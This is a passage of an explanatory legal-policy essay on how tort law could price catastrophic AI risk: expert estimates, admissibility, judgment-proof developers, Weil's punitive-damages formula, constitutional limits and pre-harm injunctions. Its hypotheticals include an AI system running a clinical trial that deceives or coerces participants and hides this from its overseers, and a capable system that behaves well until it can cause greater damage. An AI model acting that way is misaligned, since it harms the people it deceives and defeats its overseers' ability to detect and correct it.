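If the jurors think each expert is equally likely to be right, the simple average gives the correct expected loss. But the low estimate then has almost no effect on the award. If the developer's expert had said one in a billion instead of one in a million, each award would be about fifty cents lower. The result would depend mainly on how far the jury trusted the expert with the higher estimate, which would give the residents' lawyers a strong incentive to find an expert whose estimate is high.

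### Why the experts could disagree so much

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with drug safety. When a new drug might damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and roughly what it costs. They still need to find out how often the drug causes it, which they can do by giving the drug to patients and counting the cases.

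No one can estimate the chance of an unprecedented AI disaster by counting past cases, and a clean record is only limited evidence that the chance is low. If a system runs for n years without a disaster, the usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below about 3/n. Showing that the chance is below 0.1% a year would therefore take about 3,000 years of disaster-free operation. Running 3,000 copies for one year would not be equivalent, because copies of the same model share the same faults.

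Developers also replace their models long before much evidence about them has built up. Carpenter and colleagues discuss a 2024 exercise by the research organization RAND, in which teams playing terrorists planned biological attacks. Access to a language model made little difference to how good the plans were. The result is useful evidence about the models the teams had, but models have since improved so much that it gives little guidance on the risk in 2026.

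A deeper problem is that some disasters may happen in ways nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that "God alone knows." An expert can argue about the odds of an imagined disaster but cannot list the unimagined ones or add up their chances. People also tend to assume that the worst thing they remember is about as bad as things can get, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

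The probability of a disaster is hard to estimate even when experts can describe the disaster in detail. Suppose the region's power and water fail only if five things happen in sequence: the AI system misreads a sensor, issues a dangerous command, gets past an automatic check, escapes the operators' notice and does damage that they cannot quickly repair. If each step has a 25% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.25 to the fifth power, or about 0.1%. At 50% a step it is about 3%, and at 10% a step it is one in 100,000. Two engineers who disagree only moderately about each step could therefore reach awards of $10 and $31,250.

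### Estimates from invented disasters

Carpenter and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from terrorism insurance. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, American insurers have to estimate what they would lose in attacks that have never happened. One official questionnaire describes a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium, set off at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the southwest. Insurers have to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

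For AI, one team would write a similarly detailed account of a disaster. In an example from the paper, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and spreads it through twenty New York subway cars. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, would then estimate the likelihood of those events over a given period and their cost. The organization running the exercise would combine the estimates with data from real events, publish the result and repeat the process with an account of a new disaster.

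To calculate the expected yearly loss, an analyst multiplies each disaster's estimated yearly frequency by its average cost and adds the results. An analyst who considers only past events will underestimate the risk. If disasters that have never happened account for $1 billion a year in expected losses and an analyst counts only a fifth of that amount, the estimate will be $800 million too low.

This comparison assumes the underwriters' figures are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues concede that there is no "reality check" on the figures until a disaster occurs, and they allow for random errors, which make the estimates less precise but don't shift their average. But underwriters who read the same articles and talk to the same engineers could all be wrong in the same direction, and repeating the exercise would not reveal that.

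Separating the two groups should at least prevent the people who invent a disaster from also deciding how likely it is. Underwriters might put the odds of a frightening but far-fetched account close to zero. The paper lists several other weaknesses. Writers may favor dramatic or familiar disasters, and the basic model does not account for one failure setting off others. An AI system with harmful aims might also choose a method that nobody had published.

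The method might help the residents most by providing evidence of carelessness. A good account identifies where someone could have stopped the disaster, such as at a manual valve that the operators could have closed. If the developer had read such a published account and connected the system anyway, it would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

The method would also give the residents a published probability estimate that predates their lawsuit. But that estimate would probably describe AI systems in general, so their expert would still have to adapt it to the risk created by this developer's decision to connect this system.

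### Would a judge admit the 0.1% estimate?

In federal court, the residents' expert would have to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence before the jury could hear the estimate. The judge must find the expert qualified and the testimony helpful. Under wording that took effect in December 2023, as reprinted by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, the residents must also show that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, that the expert's methods are reliable, and that the opinion applies those methods reliably to the case. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for judges, says that under the amended rule judges should also check that experts do not overstate what their methods can prove.

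"More likely than not" refers here to the expert's reliability, so a judge who was confident that the expert had used a sound method could admit an estimate that the disaster's probability is 0.1%, or even one in a million.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed five factors judges can consider when assessing an expert's method: whether anyone can test it, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, how often it produces errors, whether standards govern its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. The list is flexible, and no single factor is decisive.

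Ann Petriello's expert testified before *Daubert* was decided, but the estimate of her risk would probably have fared well under these criteria. Researchers can follow patients after bowel surgery, count the blockages and calculate a margin of error. Other doctors can repeat the study, and they agree on what a blockage is.

An estimate from Carpenter's method would do worse. Its users could publish their work and write rules for choosing scenarios and underwriters. They could also test parts of the estimate, for example by running the AI system in a simulated control room and counting its dangerous commands. But they could not test the final 0.1% figure or give its error rate. The method is also too new to be widely accepted. That would matter even more in Illinois state courts, which still require general acceptance for new scientific methods.

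A court can reject an expert with strong credentials, as happened in *Daubert*. The families in that case blamed birth defects on Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug, and the Supreme Court sent their case back to the Ninth Circuit. That court rejected their experts, who had researched the drug solely for the lawsuit and had not explained their methods. It complained of having "only the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability." A famous AI researcher who told the court only that the chance of disaster was 0.1% would be offering much the same thing. A published estimate that predated the lawsuit would be stronger, because the Ninth Circuit gave weight to research done independently of litigation.

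The residents could cite a more favorable 2017 Ninth Circuit decision, which held that expert testimony can be reliable without published studies, particularly when a disease is so rare that few researchers study it. The developer would reply that experts on even a rare disease have actual cases to study.

It could also cite a 2022 ruling in litigation over stolen Marriott customer data. The judge there listed further considerations, including whether the expert's field is known to produce reliable results on the type of question at issue. AI safety researchers have run many tests of how models behave, but they have no record of correctly estimating the odds of one-in-a-thousand disasters.

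Since 1997, appeals courts have reviewed these decisions only for abuse of discretion, so two trial judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same expert and both be upheld. But a federal judge who doubts that a method is reliable cannot admit the evidence and leave the jury to decide its weight. The South Carolina Supreme Court was less strict about the odds in Belinda Pearson's case, though nobody there was relying on a new kind of forecast.

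### Patient records and personal estimates

The courts that allowed damages for small future risks could rely on medical statistics, and even the asbestos workers whose claims failed had studies of people with the same disease.

Published AI forecasts often don't estimate the probability or costs of a disaster. Ramakrishnan notes that some leading researchers and executives expect AI agents to surpass every human in substantially all fields within the decade. That greater ability could lower or raise the risk, since a more capable system might run the region's power and water more safely or be harder to stop when it failed. Carpenter and colleagues list *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 account of how AI might develop over the next few years, as an example of scenario writing. Under their method, underwriters would still have to estimate the scenario's probability and costs.

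Some AI researchers give personal estimates of the chance of catastrophe, and a few put the chance of human extinction above 10%. These figures usually cover every developer and every way AI could go wrong, but the residents would need to know how much of that danger came from one careless decision. If a jury accepted a 10% chance and attributed a hundredth of it to the developer, it would arrive at 0.1%. An error in that share would distort the award as much as an error in the 10%, and the researcher's estimate would provide no basis for the share.

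A judge might still let the jury hear that many experts were worried, as evidence of what a reasonable developer should have considered. This evidence would be relevant to breach even if none of the experts' numbers were reliable enough to determine damages.

The best evidence of the odds may be in the developer's own files. Its engineers know how the system works, and they may have estimated the chance of failure before connecting it. But Ramakrishnan warns of a disincentive to investigate, and scaled damages would add to it. If an engineer wrote in a memo that the chance was 1% instead of 0.1%, the total award could rise from $1 billion to $10 billion, so a developer might prefer that its engineers not write down such estimates.

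### How large the loss would be

Suppose everyone accepts the 0.1% chance, but estimates of each resident's loss range from $200,000 to $3 million. The scaled award would then fall between $200 and $3,000, a much narrower range than the $1 to $100,000 in the table. Courts also tolerate more uncertainty about the amount of a loss than about whether it will occur.

Insurers already make estimates of this kind. The Atlanta questionnaire mainly asks them how much they would lose in an explosion, and they can start with the buildings and workers they cover nearby. The questionnaire is therefore a stronger precedent for estimating the cost of an AI disaster than its probability.

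The size of the loss can also depend on a small chance. Suppose that if the system fails, there is a 90% chance that engineers restore power and water quickly and each resident loses $100,000, and a 10% chance that they cannot and each resident loses $9.1 million. The average loss is (0.90 × $100,000) + (0.10 × $9.1 million), or $1 million, and 91% of it comes from the less likely outcome. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, jurors who used the most likely loss, $100,000, would award each resident $100, while jurors who used the average would award $1,000.

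Residents could face a similar problem after the system had failed if they sued in an all-or-nothing state before anyone knew whether the engineers would succeed. As with the patient's scarred kidneys, the 10% chance of the worse outcome would count toward damages only if the judge treated it as part of the size of the existing loss.

### Developers that cannot pay

For a developer worth $100 billion, it makes no financial difference whether a disaster would cost $1 trillion or $5 trillion, since either would bankrupt it. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analyzed the effect of limited assets on care in an article called *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A company that thinks only about money will choose the precautions that minimize this sum:

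cost of precautions + chance of disaster × (the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller)

To minimize the cost to society, it would have to use the full harm every time.

Ramakrishnan gives an example in which a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause a $200 billion disaster. The developer can choose among three safety programs. The table adds totals and the option of doing nothing.

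| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost to society, including expected harm | Developer's expected cost if it is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive program is best for society, but the basic one is best for this developer under strict liability, where a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it has been. The comprehensive program would cost the developer another $190 million and reduce its expected liability by only $45 million, because it can never lose more than $5 billion.

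Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here because a developer that takes enough care may owe nothing. This also gives a company's lawyers an argument for more testing and better safeguards. With these numbers, the argument only partly succeeds. If courts accepted the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer would choose it, since $50 million with no liability is cheaper than $60 million. But if courts required the comprehensive program, the developer would save money by choosing the basic one and accepting the 1% chance of bankruptcy, so the stricter standard of care would leave the public less safe.

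Damages scaled to the risk would change the developer's choice. The highest award, $4 billion if it did nothing, is less than its $5 billion in assets, so it would have to take the whole expected harm into account. The comprehensive program would cost it at most $400 million, far less than any alternative. This assumes that everyone at risk sues and that courts measure the risk correctly. If courts estimated every probability at a hundredth of its true value, the developer would choose the basic program again.

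Insurance could provide more money for victims, but only up to a point. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, distinguishes catastrophes that insurers could cover from those they could not, and notes that most earlier research on AI liability had ignored catastrophic losses. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that broad strict liability would also make people pay twice, through higher prices for AI products and through their own health insurance premiums. This objection is serious for ordinary accidents but weaker for the regional disaster, because the residents' own insurers would face a million claims at once and might fail too.

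Another approach is to charge developers more for the harms they can afford. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2024) model products such as self-driving cars, which cause ordinary accidents and might also cause harm too large for full liability to be practical. They find that making the company pay more than the actual harm in ordinary cases can benefit society by discouraging the company from giving the AI too much control, even if this reduces spending on research. For example, the company might owe $1.5 million for a crash that causes $1 million in harm.

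Chen and Hua's results are less encouraging when research can target the extreme risk specifically, because liability then cannot produce the best outcome. A likely reason is that a fix that prevents only the disaster doesn't reduce ordinary crashes, so it doesn't lower the company's bill. In a later version of their model, regulations limiting the extreme risk can work better than liability. The surcharge would not help the region's residents in any case, because the system controlling their power and water has not yet caused any ordinary losses.

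## Weil's proposal: punitive damages for disasters that did not happen

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would also make developers pay extra for harms they can afford to compensate, but he would base the extra amount on the disaster they risked. If an AI system causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the victims would collect punitive damages reflecting the catastrophe's expected cost. Weil proposed this in a January 2024 draft, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The paper, now titled *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, is due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027.

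### Collecting for the risk in a smaller case

Weil's argument starts with harms for which no court could collect full damages. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he said these include human extinction, disasters that shut down the legal system, and losses too large for any company or insurer to pay. As with the $1 trillion power failure, the threat of a later lawsuit gives the developer too little reason to prevent such harms. Weil would make the developer pay earlier, when the same danger has caused a harm small enough to compensate.

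The threshold for punitive damages depends on how much insurance a developer can buy. Weil believes current policies top out at about $10 billion, although his paper used a threshold of $1 trillion. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for any developer that proved it could buy more coverage. A developer with a $100 billion policy would owe punitive damages only for risks of harm above that amount, because ordinary damages could address smaller harms. The business that nearly lost $50 million of data in a break-in could therefore collect no punitive damages without evidence that the agent might have done something vastly worse.

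In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. The drug harms 100 participants, who lose $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. Suppose the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss from that risk is $2 billion. Split among the 100 participants, this would give each of them another $20 million in punitive damages, or 200 times their actual loss.

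That is an enormous windfall, but the purpose is to make developers expect to pay for the risks they take. (Weil's draft also considers a law sending part of the money to an AI safety fund.)

Weil's proposal still requires that someone suffer actual harm. The families near the chemical plant could not sue if the AI agent left without damaging anything. If it had wrecked a $10,000 pump, the plant's owner could sue and might collect large punitive damages for the danger to the families.

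### The formula

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected cost of the harms too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct could be expected to cause. Dividing CP by CT gives the plaintiff's share.

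EP measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average EP across all compensable harms, so a plaintiff whose injury is closely related to the catastrophe gets more than the average.

Suppose N is $1 billion and the clinical-trial system does $5 million of harm by deceiving patients and another $5 million by misreading labels on drug bottles. Making the system more honest would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe, so EP is 0.9 for the deceived patients. Teaching it to read labels would hardly reduce that risk, so EP is 0.1 for the patients harmed by misread labels. The deceived patients suffered half the harm, and their EP is 1.8 times the average of 0.5, so they would share $1 billion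 × 0.5 × 1.8, or $900 million. The other patients would share $100 million.

If the developer fixed only the label problem, it would save $5 million in compensatory damages, but the deceived patients would then collect the whole $1 billion in punitive damages. To lower that amount, the developer would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe, or prevent every smaller harm so that nobody was left to sue.

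### A $10 million loss and a $10 trillion disaster

Suppose the clinical-trial case, with its $10 million in compensatory damages, instead involved a one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected cost would be $1 billion (0.0001 × $10 trillion), so punitive damages would be 100 times the compensatory damages.

Weil suggests estimating the probability by testing the AI system. For each route by which it might cause a catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that it is capable of doing so and the chance that it would do so if it could. If those chances are 5% and 0.2%, the probability of a catastrophe by that route is 0.05 × 0.002, or one in 10,000. Adding up the expected harm from every tested route gives a minimum for N, because evaluators may miss some routes.

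The jury would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it when training or deploying the system. The later failure is hard to weigh as evidence because it suggests that the system was more dangerous than the developer believed, but it also makes a future catastrophe less likely, since the developer will probably withdraw the system.

The $1 billion figure assumes that the smaller harm was certain to occur. If it had only a 10% chance of occurring, the developer would expect to pay $100 million in punitive damages for a $1 billion risk. Weil's formula corrects for this because CT is the *expected* compensable harm, which would be $1 million instead of $10 million, raising the award to $10 billion. But Weil also says juries could estimate CT from the harm the system has actually done, which would remove the correction.

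| Chance of the $10 million harm | Punitive award using actual harm | Developer's expected payment | Punitive award using expected harm | Developer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% | $1 billion | $100 million | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% | $1 billion | $10 million | $100 billion | $1 billion |

Using expected harm gives the right incentive in every row, provided the developer can pay. But an award of $100 billion would take everything the developer in the regional power example owns, and a smaller company could not pay even $10 billion. The rarer the smaller harms are, the more likely it is that the punitive damages will also be uncollectable.

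### Malice, recklessness and strict liability

American courts usually reserve punitive damages for conduct much worse than carelessness. Section 908 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts requires outrageous conduct, such as acting with an evil motive or "reckless indifference" to others' rights. The American Law Institute's new remedies volume covers punitive damages in sections 39 to 41.

Weil thinks plaintiffs could rarely prove malice or recklessness against an AI developer, so he would allow punitive damages without either. A careful person can create the same uninsurable risk as a reckless one, and ordinary damages will deter neither. He would also like courts to hold developers strictly liable by treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite.

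Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would accept strict liability. Under the Restatement (Third), an activity in common usage can't be abnormally dangerous, and dangerous AI capabilities may soon be common. He also thinks negligence law can cover more cases than Weil does. Weil argues that negligence law doesn't cover cases where a model behaves dangerously in a way that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be negligent, just as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to take.

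Weil thinks a developer that argued in its defense that it could not reduce the danger would expose itself to punitive damages under existing law. This might help a plaintiff who found a memo warning of a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe. But the jury would still have to decide that going ahead at those odds was reckless, and no existing rule would require it to multiply the odds by $10 trillion.

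### An oil company, an insurer and a cigarette maker

Even if a court dropped the malice requirement, the Due Process Clause would limit the size of the award because it prohibits grossly excessive punitive damages. Three Supreme Court decisions have shaped that limit.

The most helpful case for Weil is *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). TXO, an oil company, had promised Alliance 22% of the revenue from the oil and gas under a piece of land in West Virginia. It then paid another company $6,000 for a worthless deed to the same oil and gas and went to court, hoping to force Alliance to accept less. Alliance won $19,000 to cover the cost of defending itself and $10 million in punitive damages, about 526 times as much.

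The Supreme Court upheld the award. Justice Stevens, writing for three of the six justices who voted to uphold it, compared it with what Alliance would have lost if the scheme had worked, which Alliance put at $5 million to $8.3 million. He quoted a West Virginia example in which a man fires a gun into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses, but a jury could award thousands of dollars to discourage him from doing it again. The other three justices had different reasons for upholding the award. Weil's reasoning about AI is much like Stevens's, although TXO intended to cause the larger loss and a careless developer does not.

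*State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003) is much less helpful. Curtis Campbell caused a fatal car crash in Utah. His insurer, State Farm, refused to settle for his $50,000 policy limit and assured him his assets were safe. After a jury awarded $185,849 against him, State Farm's lawyer suggested he put his house up for sale. State Farm eventually paid, but Campbell and his wife sued it and won $1 million in compensatory damages and $145 million in punitive damages.

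The Supreme Court found the punitive award excessive by six votes to three. It said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional, and that when compensatory damages are substantial, the limit may be one to one. In the clinical-trial case, a nine-to-one ratio would allow $90 million in punitive damages and a one-to-one ratio would allow $10 million, compared with the $1 billion Weil wants. Suppose the developer could eliminate both the $10 million harm and the risk of catastrophe for $300 million. It would do so if it expected to owe $1.01 billion in total damages, but not if the most it could owe was $100 million.

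The court also rejected an argument close to Weil's. Utah's highest court had reasoned that the penalty had to be large because State Farm would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. An economist would make the same argument about a developer that pays only when a rare warning occurs. The justices thought the Utah court's reasoning had little to do with the Campbells' actual harm. They did leave room for higher ratios when an especially bad act causes only a small financial loss. A court might therefore approve TXO's ratio after a $20,000 break-in, but the punitive award would still be only about $10.5 million.

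In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the widow of a Marlboro smoker won about $800,000 in compensatory damages and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, partly because the defendant cannot defend itself against their claims. Jurors may still consider harm to others when deciding how bad the conduct was. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Rules on Punitive Damages* notes that it may be hard to tell whether a jury has respected this distinction.

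A court applying Weil's formula would openly ignore the distinction, because nearly all of the $1 billion is for danger to strangers. If the $10 trillion disaster hurt 330 million Americans equally, each would lose about $30,000, and the 100 trial participants would together lose about $3 million. Even without a reduction for the low odds, adding that potential harm to their $10 million would raise the nine-to-one limit only from $90 million to about $117 million.

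A lawyer defending the formula could argue that *Williams* concerned smokers who might bring their own suits, whereas nobody else has been hurt by the AI system, and that the developer could contest the risk estimate at trial. But *State Farm* refers to potential harm "to the plaintiff," which makes this argument difficult. Most of the people in danger couldn't join the lawsuit, because they have no present injury, and those who have been hurt can't collect on their behalf.

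Trout warned in 2024 that the proposal would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the Due Process Clause. Given these rulings, that warning seems right for a punitive award of 100 times compensatory damages against a developer that was merely careless.

### What legislation could change

Weil believes state courts could drop the malice requirement themselves, because judges created most of tort law. But in California, where families are suing OpenAI, a statute requires proof of malice, oppression or fraud, so the legislature would have to change the statute.

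Weil would prefer legislation, because developers will take more care only if they know about the liability in advance. Waiting for judges to announce the rule in the first suitable case could be too late. A statute could establish strict liability, allow punitive damages without malice, specify the formula, and raise damages for deaths. Weil says tort awards leave out what life was worth to the person who died, so they would understate the harm of a disaster that killed a million people.

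A statute would address one of the Supreme Court's concerns in *State Farm* by giving developers fair notice of the penalty. It could also authorize large civil penalties for creating catastrophic risks. Courts compare punitive damages with the civil penalties for similar conduct, which in *State Farm* was a $10,000 fine. But neither Congress nor a state legislature can overrule the Court's reading of the Constitution, so a statute allowing 100-to-1 awards might still be struck down.

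It might be legally safer to have the developer pay the government a penalty for the risk instead of paying the plaintiff punitive damages. The amount would not have to depend on one plaintiff's losses, although the constitutional ban on excessive fines could still limit it. Such a penalty would be closer to regulation than to the tort remedy Weil proposes.

### Would juries get the number right?

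The probabilities are as uncertain here as they were for the regional power failure. Weil accepts that estimating them is a formidable problem but argues that every other policy faces it too. A regulator deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost also has to estimate the risk, and must do so before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury at least knows how the system failed.

He also argues that juries only have to be right on average. If half of them award $500 million for a $1 billion risk and half award $1.5 billion, the developer still expects to pay $1 billion. That works for a company that can survive the larger award, as long as juries don't consistently award too much or too little. But the Supreme Court repeated in *State Farm* its concern that evidence of a company's wealth can bring out juries' biases against big businesses.

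Even a tiny probability of extinction produces an enormous award. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so 8 billion deaths would cost $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of that has an expected cost of $80 billion, and a one-in-100-million chance has an expected cost of $800 million. No test could reliably distinguish those two probabilities. Neither figure includes the loss of future generations, which Weil also wants the law to make developers take seriously.

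Trout raises a separate problem. Courts would have to identify smaller harms related to the catastrophe and estimate how closely related they are. Such harms may be hard to find, and the estimates would be very uncertain. In the clinical-trial example, changing EP from 0.9 to 0.6 for the deceived patients and from 0.1 to 0.4 for the others would move $300 million from one group to the other without changing the total. Developers will still expect to pay for the overall risk if juries make random mistakes of this kind, but if juries regularly mistake embarrassing failures for dangerous ones, developers will spend their safety budgets on the wrong problems.

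### Disasters that give no warning

Weil's *The limits of liability* (2024) concedes that the method fails if no smaller, related harm is likely to occur before a catastrophe, because a developer that expects no such harm does not expect to pay punitive damages.

His clinical-trial example shows why this might happen. He suggests that the system may have revealed its dishonesty early because it had narrow goals, planned only for the near future or did not understand its situation well. A more capable system might behave perfectly until it could do much greater damage. Developers would then pay punitive damages for clumsy systems but not for the most dangerous ones.

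The 2026 break-ins are evidence that at least some dangerous behavior comes to light early. But none of the companies whose systems the agents entered appears to have sued, and the economic-loss rule might defeat a negligence claim if one did. Without a successful claim for the smaller harm, a court would usually not award punitive damages for the larger risk.

Weil identifies other gaps. A foreign developer may have no assets in the country where its victims live, and governments are often immune from lawsuits. Even if a government allowed people to sue it, its officials would probably care more about politics than about damages. Some contributions to a disaster are also too remote for tort law. If one company publishes research that helps its rivals catch up, and a leading lab responds by rushing out a dangerous model, Weil does not think victims could hold the first company liable.

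### Would developers stop looking for dangers?

Ramakrishnan's warning that liability discourages developers from investigating harm applies to safety tests too. A test that reveals a danger can help a plaintiff prove both that the product caused the harm and that the company knew about the risk, which can support punitive damages. Federal agencies can order car and chemical manufacturers to run tests anyway, but he sees no comparable regime for AI. Society also depends unusually heavily on AI developers for this information because they have most of the experts and the newest models.

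Like scaled damages, Weil's formula would strengthen the disincentive to test, since a developer's own test results would be the best evidence of N. His definition of N partly addresses this. The jury would use what the developer knew *or reasonably should have known*, so ignorance would not necessarily reduce the award. But if nobody ran a test, it would be hard to prove what it would have found, particularly if the developer had since retired the model.

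Developers might also release models in ways that make harm harder to trace. When customers use a model through the developer's own servers, the logs can connect it to a cyberattack. If the developer lets anyone download the model, victims may never be able to prove which model the attackers used. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would reward this choice, whereas under negligence a jury could hold the company responsible for releasing the model carelessly. But under either rule, victims would still have to connect the model to the attack.

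Very large awards could also make a developer more reckless after something has gone wrong. A company that expects a judgment it can't pay has little more to lose, so it may rush out a riskier product in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan makes this point about enormous harms, but a $10 billion punitive award for a $10 million harm could put a company in the same position.

Weil suggests several laws that might help. Legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate or disclose the harm they cause, and on developers that never hired independent evaluators. They could also make officers and directors personally liable if a company that never hired such evaluators caused a catastrophe. Personal liability would matter even to people whose company was about to go bankrupt. Finally, legislatures could penalize a developer for omitting a precaution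 that a comparable company had used.

Ramakrishnan doubts that this would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks, and to give outsiders the power to check their work before anyone is hurt. Weil replies that nobody yet knows how to write rules that would make very capable AI safe, and that liability leaves the problem to the companies best placed to solve it. That argument is weaker if liability also discourages those companies from studying the problem. Weil does favor compulsory insurance, under which insurers would charge a developer for the risk as soon as it deployed a dangerous system, even if no smaller harm reached a court.

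## Acting before the loss: the Wilsonville injunction and nuclear accident insurance

Weil's proposed punitive damages depend on a smaller accident happening first. A judge can sometimes stop a dangerous activity before any accident, and a legislature can make a company arrange in advance to pay for one. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court made a company dig up a hazardous-waste landfill, although the disaster its neighbors feared had not happened. Since 1957 Congress has required nuclear power companies to arrange in advance for compensating accident victims.

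### The landfill above the coal mine

In 1977 SCA Services was burying chemical waste on 130 acres in and beside the village of Wilsonville. The waste included arsenic, mercury, cyanide and PCBs, toxic chemicals once common in electrical equipment. Most of it was in steel drums, which workers laid in seven trenches and covered with clay. The village sued that April, and the county and the state attorney general brought similar claims. After a 104-day trial, the judge ordered SCA to close the site, remove the waste and the contaminated soil, and restore the land. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the order in *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services, Inc.* (1981).

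No statistics existed on how often landfills like this one failed, so the experts reasoned from its construction and the ground beneath it. An abandoned coal mine lay 312 feet down. The miners had left about half the coal as pillars, and a mining engineer testified that pillars can fail in any mine when the stresses on them shift. If the ground sank, the trenches could break open. LexPlug's *The Village of Wilsonville et al. v. SCA Services, Inc.*, a summary for law students, adds that the soil was more permeable than SCA had claimed, that many drums arrived rusting or leaking, and that experts feared the buried chemicals might react and explode.

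SCA also had evidence in its favor. Groundwater drained away from the village, which bought its water from a nearby town, and an expert for the state thought engineers could repair any damage from sinking ground. The state's environmental agency had licensed the site and issued 185 permits for particular deliveries. The court still found that the site was a nuisance to the public and to its neighbors. The permits did not protect SCA because the agency had relied on inaccurate data from the company. An AI developer that had misinformed a government safety tester could likewise expect no protection from that tester's approval.

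Illinois Issues (1981) reported that waste companies around the country followed the case because it tested whether a community could attack a licensed business as a public nuisance. Later evidence supported the village. Geologists from the Illinois State Geological Survey found that some chemicals had moved as much as 50 feet in about three years, at least 100 times as fast as predicted.

### How likely the harm must be

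The majority found it "highly probable" that the landfill would cause substantial injury. It gave no percentage, but the phrase suggests a chance well above 50%. On that reading, neighbors need stronger proof to prevent a future injury than an injured person needs to recover damages. The higher standard may be justified because a mistaken injunction can close a lawful business altogether.

The appeals court had been more flexible. It relied on a comment in the Restatement (Second) of Torts under which judges should consider a threat's seriousness together with its imminence, and be slower to call a threat remote when the harm would be grave. Justice Ryan agreed with the Illinois Supreme Court's result but wanted a similar sliding scale for extremely dangerous activities. In LexPlug's summary of his opinion, a judge should be able to stop an activity that threatens a catastrophe even if the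 catastrophe is not highly probable.

Ryan's scale needs some way of matching probability to harm. One option, borrowed from economics, is to issue the order when the expected loss exceeds the cost of complying:

lowest chance that justifies the order = cost of the order ÷ size of the loss

Take the regional power and water system, with its $300 million manual controls.

| Size of the possible loss | Lowest chance that would justify a $300 million order | Chance needed for damages under the all-or-nothing rule |
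|---|---|---|
| $400 million | 75% | Above 50% |
| $600 million | 50% | Above 50% |
| $30 billion | 1% | Above 50% |
| $1 trillion | 0.03% | Above 50% |

On this version of the sliding scale, the region's residents, with their 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion loss, would get the manual controls.

The judge would also need a less exact estimate than a jury awarding scaled damages. If one expert put the chance of harm at one in a thousand and another at one in ten, scaled damages would differ by a factor of 100, but both estimates would justify the same order. An estimate of one in a million, however, would not justify that order.

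The scale becomes dangerous when the possible loss is enormous. If human extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, the formula would justify a $300 million order at a chance of about one in 270 million. Nobody can measure odds that small, so a plaintiff with a frightening enough theory could stop almost any AI project. A court using Ryan's approach would need to insist on good evidence of how the disaster could happen, as Wilsonville's experts provided. It would also have to count the benefits people would lose if the system were switched off, which might be worth far more than $300 million.

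Most courts have been stricter than Ryan. A Tennessee court in 1989 required an injury that was "imminent and certain," and a Michigan court in 1975 refused to act on a "bare possibility." Some judges seem to assume that victims can collect damages later. Smith (2005), in *Re-Validating the Doctrine of Anticipatory Nuisance*, argued that courts should weigh both the probability and the magnitude of an injury. He also wanted legislatures to specify what evidence establishes a "reasonable certainty of harm" for an injunction, which is similar wording to the rule for damages.

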